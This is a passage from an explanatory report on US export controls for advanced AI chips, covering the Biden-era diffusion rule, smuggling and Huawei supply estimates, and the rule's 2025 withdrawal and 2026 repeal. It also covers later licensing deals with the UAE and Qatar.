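- **Israel** was in the same group as Yemen, as Glueck pointed out in remarks that Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs* reported in May 2025. Nvidia designs much of the networking equipment for its AI clusters in Israel, at a company it bought in 2020.
- **Switzerland** had opened Alps, a public research supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips about as strong as the H100, in September 2024. A second machine of the same size would have used about a fifth of the country's allocation.
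- **Singapore** can buy American F-35 fighter jets, and still had no better access to chips than most of the world. Patel and his colleagues took this as a sign of how strongly Washington suspected that smugglers were using Singapore.
- **India** faced a cap, yet in February 2025 its government agreed with the Trump administration to draw up a joint plan for building large American AI systems in India.

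The suspicion about smuggling had some basis. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. These figures are a good reason to check buyers in Malaysia and Singapore more closely, but they give much less support to caps on Poland or Switzerland, or to the location limits.

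Defenders could also reply that the middle group's limits were negotiable, since a government could double its allocation by signing an agreement with Washington. For some countries, the rule was an improvement. Patel and his colleagues noted that it would have let buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia import small orders without a license. Countries like India, Poland and Switzerland, which had been free to buy before, had the most reason to complain.

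The diplomatic harm is hard to measure because BIS dropped enforcement before anyone reached a cap. The Indian agreement shows one likely response, asking Washington for better terms. Harithas expected a slower response, in which middle countries might treat dependence on the United States as a risk to reduce, as Western governments already did with China, and distance themselves without an open break.

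### The warning about China

In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to scrap the rule, warning that it would drive customers to "unregulated cheap substitutes" from China. Companies had been making this argument for months. Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, wrote that the planned framework guaranteed that the United States would "cede most of the world's advanced AI implementations to China." In January 2025 he added that it would shrink the world chip market for American companies by 80 percent and hand it to the Chinese. Nvidia's Ned Finkle said the rule would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security. Microsoft called it a "gift" to China's AI sector and compared the danger to the rapid spread of Chinese 5G suppliers a decade earlier.

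Glueck's 80 percent doesn't fit the Epoch AI figures, in which all countries other than the United States and China together took 18 percent of the world's AI computing power. The United States and the 18 partner countries, where most of the chips went, would have remained open. Nvidia's large foreign revenue doesn't change this much, because the company reports some sales by where the customer is billed. Customers billed in Singapore made up 18 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025, but chips shipped there made up less than 2 percent.

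A better argument came from history. Breaking Defense (2025) recalled that after the United States limited drone exports, Chinese drones arguably flooded the world market. The 5G comparison is similar. But China could make both drones and 5G equipment in large numbers, and Huawei built most of its 5G business while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could still produce its chips. Whether middle countries could have switched to Chinese AI chips depended on how many of those chips were available.

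### How many chips Huawei could make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of them that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. His figure was probably far too low, as Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made about 800,000, partly by using stocks of foreign components, including processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

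The comparison with Nvidia held up much better than Kessler's number. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations deliberately assumed a very high Huawei output, 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026. It still put Huawei's total computing power at only about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. The assumption for 2025 turned out to match Epoch AI's estimate exactly, and for 2026 Epoch AI expects 1.5 million:

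| 2026 estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million |

In 2026, Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI expects stocks of foreign components to run out during the year. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

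A large cluster needs far more Chinese chips than American ones to reach the same computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200. Those 300,000 chips would have been more than a third of Huawei's 2025 output. Huawei's own data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

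### How many it could export

If Beijing had wanted to win over a single middle country, such as Indonesia or Saudi Arabia, it could have matched the American allocation there. On Epoch AI's 2026 figures, an average Huawei chip is worth about 0.59 of an H100, so it would take about 85,000 of them to equal a country's three-year allocation of 50,000 H100s. That is about 6 percent of Huawei's 2026 production. Doing the same for 40 of the roughly 120 middle countries would have taken more than two years of Huawei's entire output.

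Every exported chip would also have reduced China's own supply, which was short. China had access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, including capacity its companies rented abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of the country's total. A country that smuggles in that many American chips is unlikely to export its own on a large scale, except for political reasons.

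The attempts to export Chinese AI chips that became public in 2025 were small. In May a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 servers with Huawei's AI chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. In July Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand older Ascend chips in quantities of a few thousand.

BIS also made Chinese chips legally risky to use. In guidance issued with its May 2025 announcement, it warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in violation of US export controls. Kharon, a compliance research firm, wrote that this made them "radioactive." Even storing or servicing one was presumptively illegal. A legal analysis in Mondaq noted that the warning applied to any company anywhere in the world, even if no American was involved. BIS would struggle to enforce that against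 a Chinese-owned data center in Laos, but an Indonesian bank with dollar accounts and American suppliers has reason to take it seriously. Washington could therefore discourage purchases of Chinese chips without offering unlimited numbers of American ones.

Price and intended use could make some buyers more willing to choose Huawei's chips than the raw figures suggest. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, and about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic performance per dollar, but the two provide about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model writes its answer, and most middle-country buyers wanted to run models, not train the largest ones. Huawei's weaker software would still have reduced performance, but a buyer who couldn't get Nvidia chips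 at any price might have accepted that.

The supply figures are strong evidence against the claim that China would have taken most of the market by 2027. They are weaker evidence about the 2030s, which also matter because the location limits had no end date. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, but it also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

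Harithas described how middle countries could turn toward China without relying on Huawei. Because the rule exempted published weights, these countries had a reason to favor open models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were already publishing some of the best. A company in a middle country could run them on the 1,700 H100s it could import each year without a license, regardless of what Microsoft or Oracle was allowed to build nearby.

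## How the rule was withdrawn in May 2025 and repealed in November 2026

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would repeal the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS deleted most of it on November 19, 2026.

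Many reports merged these events. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department "has rescinded" the rule, and Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* made the same claim. Some lawyers were more careful. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described a rescission that the department had "initiated," and WilmerHale called the rule "officially paused." The difference matters to a company with chips to ship:

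- An announcement that an agency plans to repeal a rule doesn't change anyone's obligations.
- A decision not to enforce a rule leaves the obligations in place but removes the likely penalty, for as long as the agency keeps to its decision.
- A repeal removes the obligations. BIS can do this only by publishing a new rule in the Federal Register.

BIS put the announcement and the enforcement decision in a single press release, which made it easy to mistake them for a repeal.

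### What BIS announced in May 2025

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS wrote that the rule would have "stifled American innovation," burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status." If anything, "dozens" was too low, since about 100 of the roughly 120 middle countries had been able to buy advanced chips without a license.

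Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries. BIS had already called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a "much simpler rule" when the administration first made its plans known, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

In the release, BIS did not mention the location limits or the training ban, or respond to the security argument for the limits. Its objections applied much more to the country groups and the paperwork than to the requirement that a US company keep half its computing power at home. The limits ended because BIS had attached them to a status that the administration was abolishing with the rest of the rule.

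In *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), WilmerHale similarly thought that the administration still wanted to keep critical AI technology from adversaries and that it was too soon to rule out stricter measures. The firm also noted that President Trump was touring the Middle East that week and that the heads of several US companies were seeking to expand their AI investments abroad.

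BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalize the repeal and would issue a replacement rule "in the future." The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that BIS gave no timetable and no outline of the replacement. Another firm, O'Melveny, expected the US to negotiate with countries individually, perhaps with caps based on particular security concerns.

BIS's own copy of the May release is dated Tuesday, May 13, and Nextgov reported it as Tuesday's news, though some references date it to May 12. Three law firms described the department as having "initiated" a rescission, but BIS's posted copy has "announced." Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) carries a note dated May 16 that BIS had published an updated release, so BIS may have changed the word.

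### Guidance in place of regulation

BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. One contained the warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. The other two partly overlapped with the diffusion rule's training controls but were much narrower.

In its policy statement on AI training, BIS warned that a company might need a license to supply chips to a cloud provider if the company knew that the provider would use them to train models for Chinese companies. According to Akin, this applied when the supplier also knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A US citizen who helped with such training might need a license too. The diffusion rule's training ban had applied regardless of the model's purpose.

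The third document listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips to China. BIS advised exporters to check whether a data center had the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, enough power for roughly 7,000 H100s.

The guidance documents are not regulations, but ignoring them can be risky. Many export rules apply only when a company has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, and WilmerHale warned that the documents could help establish that knowledge. None of the documents limited how many chips an American company could install abroad or where it could train its own models.

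### The law for the next eighteen months

BIS had left the export regulations unchanged, so in the summer of 2025 they still contained the worldwide license requirement, the country allocations and the 7 percent limit. Baker McKenzie advised that, for compliance purposes, the announcement "appears to restore" the rules from before January 2025. The firm thought it "likely" that exporters again needed licenses only for the countries under the October 2023 controls and for companies based in the embargoed countries, wherever those companies wanted to build, and that the control on model weights had "effectively been removed."

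The two sets of rules gave different answers for some shipments:

| Shipment of H100s | Diffusion rule as written | Older rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to a US company's site in Norway | No license, after a certification | No license |
| 5,000 to a Polish company in Poland | License | No license |
| 5,000 to an Emirati company in the UAE | License | License |
| 1,000 to an Emirati company in the UAE | No license, under the exception for small orders | License |
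| 1,000 to a Chinese company's site in Poland | License | License |

The conflict made no practical difference for the large order to the UAE. The worldwide requirement covered every country that the older rules had covered, so BIS could still cite the current text when it demanded a license. It had stopped applying that text only to countries like Poland.

The Polish shipment broke the regulation as written. An exporter could send the chips only because BIS had promised not to act.

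The small order to the UAE raised the opposite problem, because the diffusion rule was the more lenient of the two. Kessler had told BIS officials not to enforce the rule, but that did not settle whether companies could still use its permissions, so a careful exporter would have applied for a license. Baker McKenzie thought the new license exceptions were gone, along with the new requirements. WilmerHale said it would watch how the administration treated the exception for small orders.

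The uncertainty lasted from the rule's withdrawal to its repeal. In November 2026, Morrison Foerster wrote that there had been "a lack of clarity" about parts of the rule that had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations.

BIS could have repealed the diffusion rule within weeks, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the agency from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments before issuing it. Before the repeal, BIS amended some of the same parts of the regulations but left the diffusion rule's provisions in place. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, 2026, a year after the diffusion rule, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to send certain chips to China.

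The most likely reason for the delay is that the repeal had become tied to the replacement. In May 2025 BIS had described two steps, a regulation to formalize the repeal and a later replacement. It eventually did both in one regulation, after the Commerce Department withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026. Administration officials also disagreed about the final version. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale saw this unusual wording as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule at all.

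### What a cautious exporter could rely on

Suppose an American supplier sent 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in June 2025 without a license. The risk of a penalty was small, but it didn't disappear:

- **Other prosecutors.** Kessler's order covered BIS's own enforcement officials. The Justice Department brings criminal cases under the same law.
- **Later officials.** The government generally has five years to act on an export violation. For this shipment that runs to June 2030, well into the next presidential term.
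- **The repeal.** Deleting a rule doesn't necessarily excuse earlier violations. In 1944 the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for breaking a wartime price regulation that the government had already revoked.

The supplier would have had a strong defense, though. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation, which is hard to prove after the responsible agency has publicly promised not to enforce the rule. Courts are also reluctant to punish people for relying on such official statements. The press release was probably enough to protect a supplier whose shipment was already complete.

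BIS's decision not to enforce the rule was much weaker support for a project lasting several years. A company planning to fill a campus in stages had to consider what rules would apply on the date of each shipment, because BIS could have resumed enforcement for future shipments or issued a replacement rule at any time. In November 2026, the new regulation imposed a license requirement on Brazil and Malaysia, where buyers had been importing chips freely, but exempted American companies.

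BIS kept its promise about the diffusion rule, but companies that followed only the older rules could still be in violation if they had misunderstood what those rules covered. Many had thought they did not cover renting out computing power. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing it was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But in November 2026 BIS stated that a provision from October 2023 had always required a license for chips going to a foreign data center if a Chinese company was to be the main remote user. It advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

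Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable," and National Law Review described the position as retroactive. A company could reasonably have relied on BIS's silence about the diffusion rule and still been accused of violating a rule it thought it understood.

### Whether any company obtained universal status

No holder of universal status is publicly known, and the timing makes it unlikely that there was one. BIS aimed to decide applications within 30 days, so in principle it could have approved one in the spring of 2025. But the administration that designed the status left office five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register, and companies could ship to most countries without a license until May 15.

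After May 13 there was little reason to apply for universal status, because a US company could build in Poland or India without it or its location limits. The status could still have been useful in the Gulf, where the older license requirements applied, but the administration handled Gulf projects through individual licenses and agreements between governments.

Even if a company had received universal status in April, it would not have faced a normal test of the 50 percent limit, because the next reporting date was August 1, 2025, eleven weeks after BIS stopped enforcing the rule.

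It is also unclear whether the October 2024 version of the data-center program came back into effect. It should have if the May announcement restored the earlier rules in full, but the regulations no longer contained it. A company that wanted this kind of approval would therefore have had to ask BIS which program it was applying to.

### What BIS deleted in November 2026

BIS wrote in the November regulation that the "AI Diffusion Rule has never been enforced." The rule was part of US law for about 22 months, starting in January 2025, but BIS never penalized anyone for breaking it. Several reports, and the note from Kirkland & Ellis, gave May 15 as the date when the rule was due to take effect, but that was the compliance date.

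Sources also give two dates for the release of the November regulation. BIS's announcement is dated November 15, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses that date, while Wiley and National Law Review give November 16. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced the regulation on Sunday, November 15, and filed it for public inspection the next day. The repeal took effect when the regulation was published, on Thursday, November 19.

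The table lists the main provisions of the diffusion rule and what happened to them, based on accounts by Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster.

| Provision | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement | Required a license by default to send advanced chips to any country | Deleted |
| Export classification 4E091 | Controlled the weights of the largest closed models | Deleted |
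| Foreign direct product rule for weights | Extended that control to weights produced abroad on chips under US law | Deleted |
| Exception for approved countries | Allowed unlimited chips after a certification | Deleted |
| Exception for small orders | Allowed about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year | Deleted |
| Data-center validated end user program | Offered universal and national status | Deleted |
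| Exception for chip manufacturing | Let companies ship chips for development, production and storage without a license | Kept |
| Worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips | Applied US law to most foreign-made advanced chips, wherever they were going | Kept |

The location limits and the training ban ended with the validated end user program, so BIS did not need to repeal the 50, 25 and 7 percent figures separately. BIS also did not restore the program's October 2024 version, so data center operators lost the option of a single advance approval under the program.

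Most buyers in approved countries lost nothing when BIS deleted their exception, because the worldwide license requirement was gone too. A French company, for example, could buy chips for a site in Paris without a license or a certification. Buyers in the Gulf still needed a license under an older requirement, and they lost, at least on paper, the exception that would have let them place small orders without one.

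The worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule was probably worth keeping because the new controls depend on it. Before 2025, BIS applied US law to advanced chips made abroad mainly when they were going to countries in the D groups or to companies based in the embargoed countries. Brazil is in none of those groups, so under the old scope a Brazilian company could have bought many Taiwanese-made chips directly from Taiwan without coming under US export law, which would have made the new license requirement for Brazil easy to avoid.

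## Permission by license and by agreement, May 2025 to November 2026

After May 2025, a US company choosing a foreign site for its chips had to check whether the destination required a license, but no longer had to calculate what share of its chips would be abroad. If no license was required, the company could build as much as it could pay for. If one was required, BIS decided case by case, and its decisions for the Gulf states came to depend on agreements between governments.

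### Destinations that still needed a license

BIS resumed enforcing the October 2023 license requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It exempted any that also belonged to group A:5 or A:6, whose members get easier export terms, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. Exporters therefore still needed licenses for the Gulf states but not for Malaysia. Until November 2026, a US company could have put any share of its chips in Malaysia and trained its own models there without asking BIS.

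Israel is in D:4 but also in A:6, so the destination alone does not trigger a license requirement. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Qatar, which is in D:4 but not in A:5 or A:6, needed an agreement with Washington for a similar number.

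In guidance on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the license requirement still applied to companies headquartered in the embargoed countries, wherever they built. Wise wrote in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* that the guidance closed an ambiguity left by the withdrawal of the diffusion rule.

### How officials decide an application

The exporter, often the company selling the chips or servers, applies to BIS and names the buyer, the site, the quantity and the intended use. Under a 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to refer the application to other departments, mainly Defense, State and Energy, and they have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, a committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet members and finally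 to the president.

The order allows 90 days for all of this, but that period stops running while the US government waits for assurances from a foreign government. An application for a Gulf site could therefore stay pending for months without anyone missing a deadline.

Under the October 2023 rule, officials were supposed to presume approval for a Gulf buyer with no ties to an embargoed country. But Washington blocked large shipments to the Gulf until 2025 because it feared the chips would end up in China, The Wall Street Journal reported. The license requirement stayed the same in 2025, so the change was mostly in how officials used their discretion.

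BIS can attach conditions to a license, and it generally has to keep individual applications confidential. The public knows the terms of the Gulf licenses only from press releases and officials who talked to reporters. BIS could have restricted training in one of those licenses without anyone outside the deal knowing, though no such condition has become public.

### Licenses for the Gulf

Before BIS dropped the diffusion rule, officials were considering a system in which governments would negotiate chip access directly with Washington. They also considered lowering the limit on license-free orders from 1,700 H100s to 500, according to Finance News Network.

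The UAE signed the first such agreement in May 2025, promising to further align its national security regulations with those of the United States and to protect American technology from diversion. It also committed to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025).

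The two governments also announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. The U.S. Department of Commerce said American cloud companies could use it to serve customers within 2,000 miles with little delay. This suggests the campus was meant more for running models than for training them, but the published terms did not prohibit training.

In October, BIS licensed chips for American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle, but none for G42, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE*. A US official said the approvals came after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reported that the UAE would match the value of chip shipments dollar for dollar and further licenses would depend partly on how its investment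 plans developed. Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

G42 got its first approval under the agreement in November 2025, along with Humain, a Saudi company. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

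A GB300 has about 3.8 times the TPP of an H100, so each company's approval came to about 133,000 H100-equivalents. The diffusion rule would have capped a company with national status at 100,000 at that time, rising to 120,000 in early 2026. So the first approvals for local companies were not much larger than the Biden administration had been prepared to allow.

The annual plan was far larger. If all 500,000 chips were GB300s, G42's 100,000 would equal about 380,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than the diffusion rule would have let it accumulate by the end of 2027. The other 400,000 chips, presumably for American companies, would equal about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. To install that many in the UAE under the 7 percent limit, the companies would have needed combined fleets of about 22 million H100-equivalents, close to everything Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

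### Matching compared with the location limits

The White House and the press described the UAE's matching commitment in ways that imply different requirements. The White House compared the size and power of data centers, while the license condition reported in the press was based on money, using the value of the chips shipped.

Epoch AI assumes a price of about $40,000 for this generation of chip, so 35,000 of them cost $1.4 billion. If the UAE invests the same amount in an American data center, that money also has to pay for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. If chips make up 60 percent of the total cost, it buys only 21,000 of them. Matching in dollars can therefore leave the American site with far fewer chips than the one in Abu Dhabi.

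Either version superficially resembles the 50 percent limit, since each dollar or megawatt abroad requires another at home. But the 50 percent limit applied to the company that owned the chips, while the matching condition applies to the Emirati side. If a US company with 1 million H100-equivalents worldwide put 300,000 of them in Abu Dhabi, it would have 30 percent of its total there, more than four times what the 7 percent limit allowed. Under the matching condition, the company has no share to calculate, and the Emirati money could go to one of its competitors in Texas.

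For companies with large fleets, the old limits could be easier to meet. A company with 5 million H100-equivalents could have put 350,000 in the UAE under universal status without building anything new at home, because its existing chips counted. Under matching, each new shipment to the UAE requires new investment in the United States.

It is unclear how much the matching money adds to American capacity. The UAE can meet the condition by financing a project that another investor would otherwise have financed, which changes the owners or lenders but not the number of data centers in the United States. The White House also described the condition as supporting a $1.4 trillion investment commitment that the UAE had made in March 2025, so some of the matching money may already have been promised.

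Matching also sets no maximum for the host country. The UAE could host 5 or 20 gigawatts as long as its American investments grew to match. US officials could still set a limit in the licenses, as with the 500,000 chips a year, but they could raise it without changing a regulation.

Matching addresses only one of the security arguments for the location limits, the worry that the industry would move abroad. If a host government seizes a site or steals a model from it, an equally large data center in the United States doesn't undo the damage. The security conditions in the licenses addressed theft, but neither they nor matching reduced the number of chips the host could seize.

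### The draft rule of February 2026

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered applying the Gulf approach worldwide by regulation. It sent other agencies a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to review, and a government website listed it on February 26. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have needed permission for virtually all exports of AI chips.

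Alper and Nellis, two Reuters reporters who described a document their agency had seen, and Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* gave somewhat different accounts of its tiers:

| Size of installation | Alper and Nellis | Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 chips | Possible license, with an exemption for monitored chips that the buyer can't link into a cluster | Faster approval |
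| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government | Pre-authorization, disclosure of the site's business and on-site inspections |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials | The same |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centers or security guarantees | Assurances between governments and investment in US AI infrastructure |

Tom's Hardware gave the thresholds in GB300s. If they are counted that way, 1,000 chips are about 3,800 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the diffusion rule would have let a small buyer import in a year. The top tier, which applied to a single organization's chips in one country, began at about 760,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the rule's highest ceiling for national status.

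The draft was looser than the location limits for very large sites in middle countries. A US company wanting 200,000 GB300s in the UAE under universal status would have needed a worldwide fleet of about 10.9 million H100-equivalents. Under the draft, the company or the Emirati government could have negotiated for the chips. A company could also have stayed just below the top tier in each of ten countries, since the draft as reported did not limit a company's total or the foreign share of its fleet.

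The draft was stricter than the diffusion rule for sites in allied countries. The Norwegian site with 100,000 H100s needed one certification under the diffusion rule. A site with equal computing power would have about 26,000 GB300s. Under the draft, as Tom's Hardware described it, the operator would have had to get pre-authorization, apply for a license and allow American inspectors onto the site. After May 2025, a US company could build the same site without meeting any of these requirements.

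Whether the investment condition would have applied to American operators is uncertain. Alper and Nellis described conditions for foreign firms and foreign nations, while the threshold reported by Tom's Hardware covered any single organization. Applying the condition to Microsoft would have had little effect, because the company was already investing much more in the United States than abroad.

Alper and Nellis reported that the draft also did not cover model weights. It had no known equivalent of the diffusion rule's ban on training the largest models in middle countries, so a US company that got permission for a campus could apparently have trained any model there.

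Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the rule could help stop smuggling and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he called the worldwide requirement too broad and worried that the administration would use it to bargain with allies. The draft gave officials more leverage in trade talks than the diffusion rule had. For example, the diffusion rule listed how Norway would be treated, but under the draft Norway might have had to bargain for each large site.

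On March 5 the Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules. It said they would formalize the approach of the Saudi and Emirati deals and would not resemble the "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" Biden framework. Eight days later it withdrew the draft.

### Why the department withdrew it

*US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the government website gave no reason for the withdrawal. A later version of the story quotes a US official who said the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft" and that all the reported discussions had been preliminary. These remarks do not explain why the department withdrew the rule.

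A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security. This is plausible, especially since officials later disagreed over the rule that BIS did issue in November 2026. People who had seen the draft also told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome. The administration had criticized the diffusion rule as burdensome too, and it would have had difficulty arguing that a license requirement covering Norway and Japan was simpler.

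Another objection was cost, since matching doubles the capital a foreign buyer has to raise. Tom's Hardware wrote that it would have made large clusters effectively twice as expensive for foreign buyers, but that is too strong, because a company that puts a billion dollars into an American data center owns part of a business that should earn money. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund can raise the extra capital much more easily than a cloud company in Jakarta, so a worldwide matching rule would have favored rich governments.

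### A list of approved companies for the UAE

Without a general rule, BIS went on country by country. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the UAE "enhanced favorable treatment" by moving it out of group D:4 and into A:5. Normally that would have ended the license requirement for chips, but BIS kept it for the UAE and exempted a list of approved buyers:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies
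- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, for 270 days

Other companies in the UAE could apply to join the list. BIS would assess each one on national security and foreign policy grounds, including its record of complying with export rules. To stay on the list, G42 and Core42 must also apply or become "U.S. companies." Their approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*.

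The eight American companies could now ship chips to the UAE about as freely as they could have shipped them to Norway under the diffusion rule. Microsoft could send any number of chips to its own data center in Abu Dhabi without a license, whatever the size of its fleet elsewhere. The new rule's list determined who could receive chips, but as law firms described it, the rule did not restrict what recipients could train with them.

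The exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is on the list. Anthropic is not on it, so it would need to get a license or be added to the list to install its own chips in Abu Dhabi. It could presumably rent capacity there from Amazon or Google, if BIS does not treat customers who rent computing time as end users.

BIS based the special treatment partly on the UAE's renewed commitment to matching investment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. But the new rule made that commitment harder to enforce. In October 2025 officials could withhold licenses until they saw investment plans. Under the new rule the American companies don't need licenses, so BIS would have to amend the regulation to stop their shipments. BIS kept more control over G42, whose approval has an end date.

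### The agreement with Qatar

Qatar stayed under the ordinary license requirement. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department announced an agreement to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028. According to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 were for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centers that American companies operate there. "SI" stands for "super intelligence," the administration's new term for AI. The conditions covered physical and remote access to the chips and checks on customers' identities, and BIS would monitor compliance.

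The number caps the whole country's total, which the matching condition alone would not do, but it doesn't depend on any company's fleet. If the 200,000 chips for American operators are GB300s, they amount to 760,000 H100-equivalents, and one company could in principle install all of them, even if it had no other chips. QAI's share would be about 380,000 H100-equivalents, compared with a 2027 ceiling of 320,000 for a company with national status.

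The Qatari agreement doesn't seem to have had a strict matching condition. The Commerce Department's announcement did not mention one, though it referred to a May 2025 economic partnership that included direct investment in the United States. According to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*, Qatar's commerce ministry said the agreement would "encourage reciprocal investments," and the state news agency reported no sums. So a company planning a Gulf campus can't assume that terms from Abu Dhabi will apply in Doha.

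### The American AI exports program

In July 2025, President Trump also ordered a program to help American companies sell AI systems abroad, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. The program promotes packages that combine chips, models, data systems, security and cloud services, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

Groups of companies could propose such packages from April to June 2026, and the department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the department selected 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* noted that selection brought government support but was not an export contract. A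 second route, for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, was to open on November 30.

The law firm Pillsbury listed the program's likely benefits as government advocacy, priority review of export licenses and referrals for federal financing. Only the priority review directly affects where a company can build. It could shorten the wait for a license for a site in Saudi Arabia, but it doesn't guarantee approval, and it doesn't help in Poland, where chips need no license. The program's published terms don't limit the share of computing power that a participant can place abroad or the models it can train there.

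Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the administration should use the program as a tool of foreign policy rather than simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. This criticism has some force, since the program selected companies like Microsoft, which already sells cloud services around the world. The program would make more difference if it brought American systems to countries where companies saw too little profit to go on their own.

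### Bills to put US buyers first

Some members of Congress wanted to control the order in which chipmakers served customers. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act. The Senate included it in its annual defense bill and passed the bill 77 to 20 in October 2025 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025).

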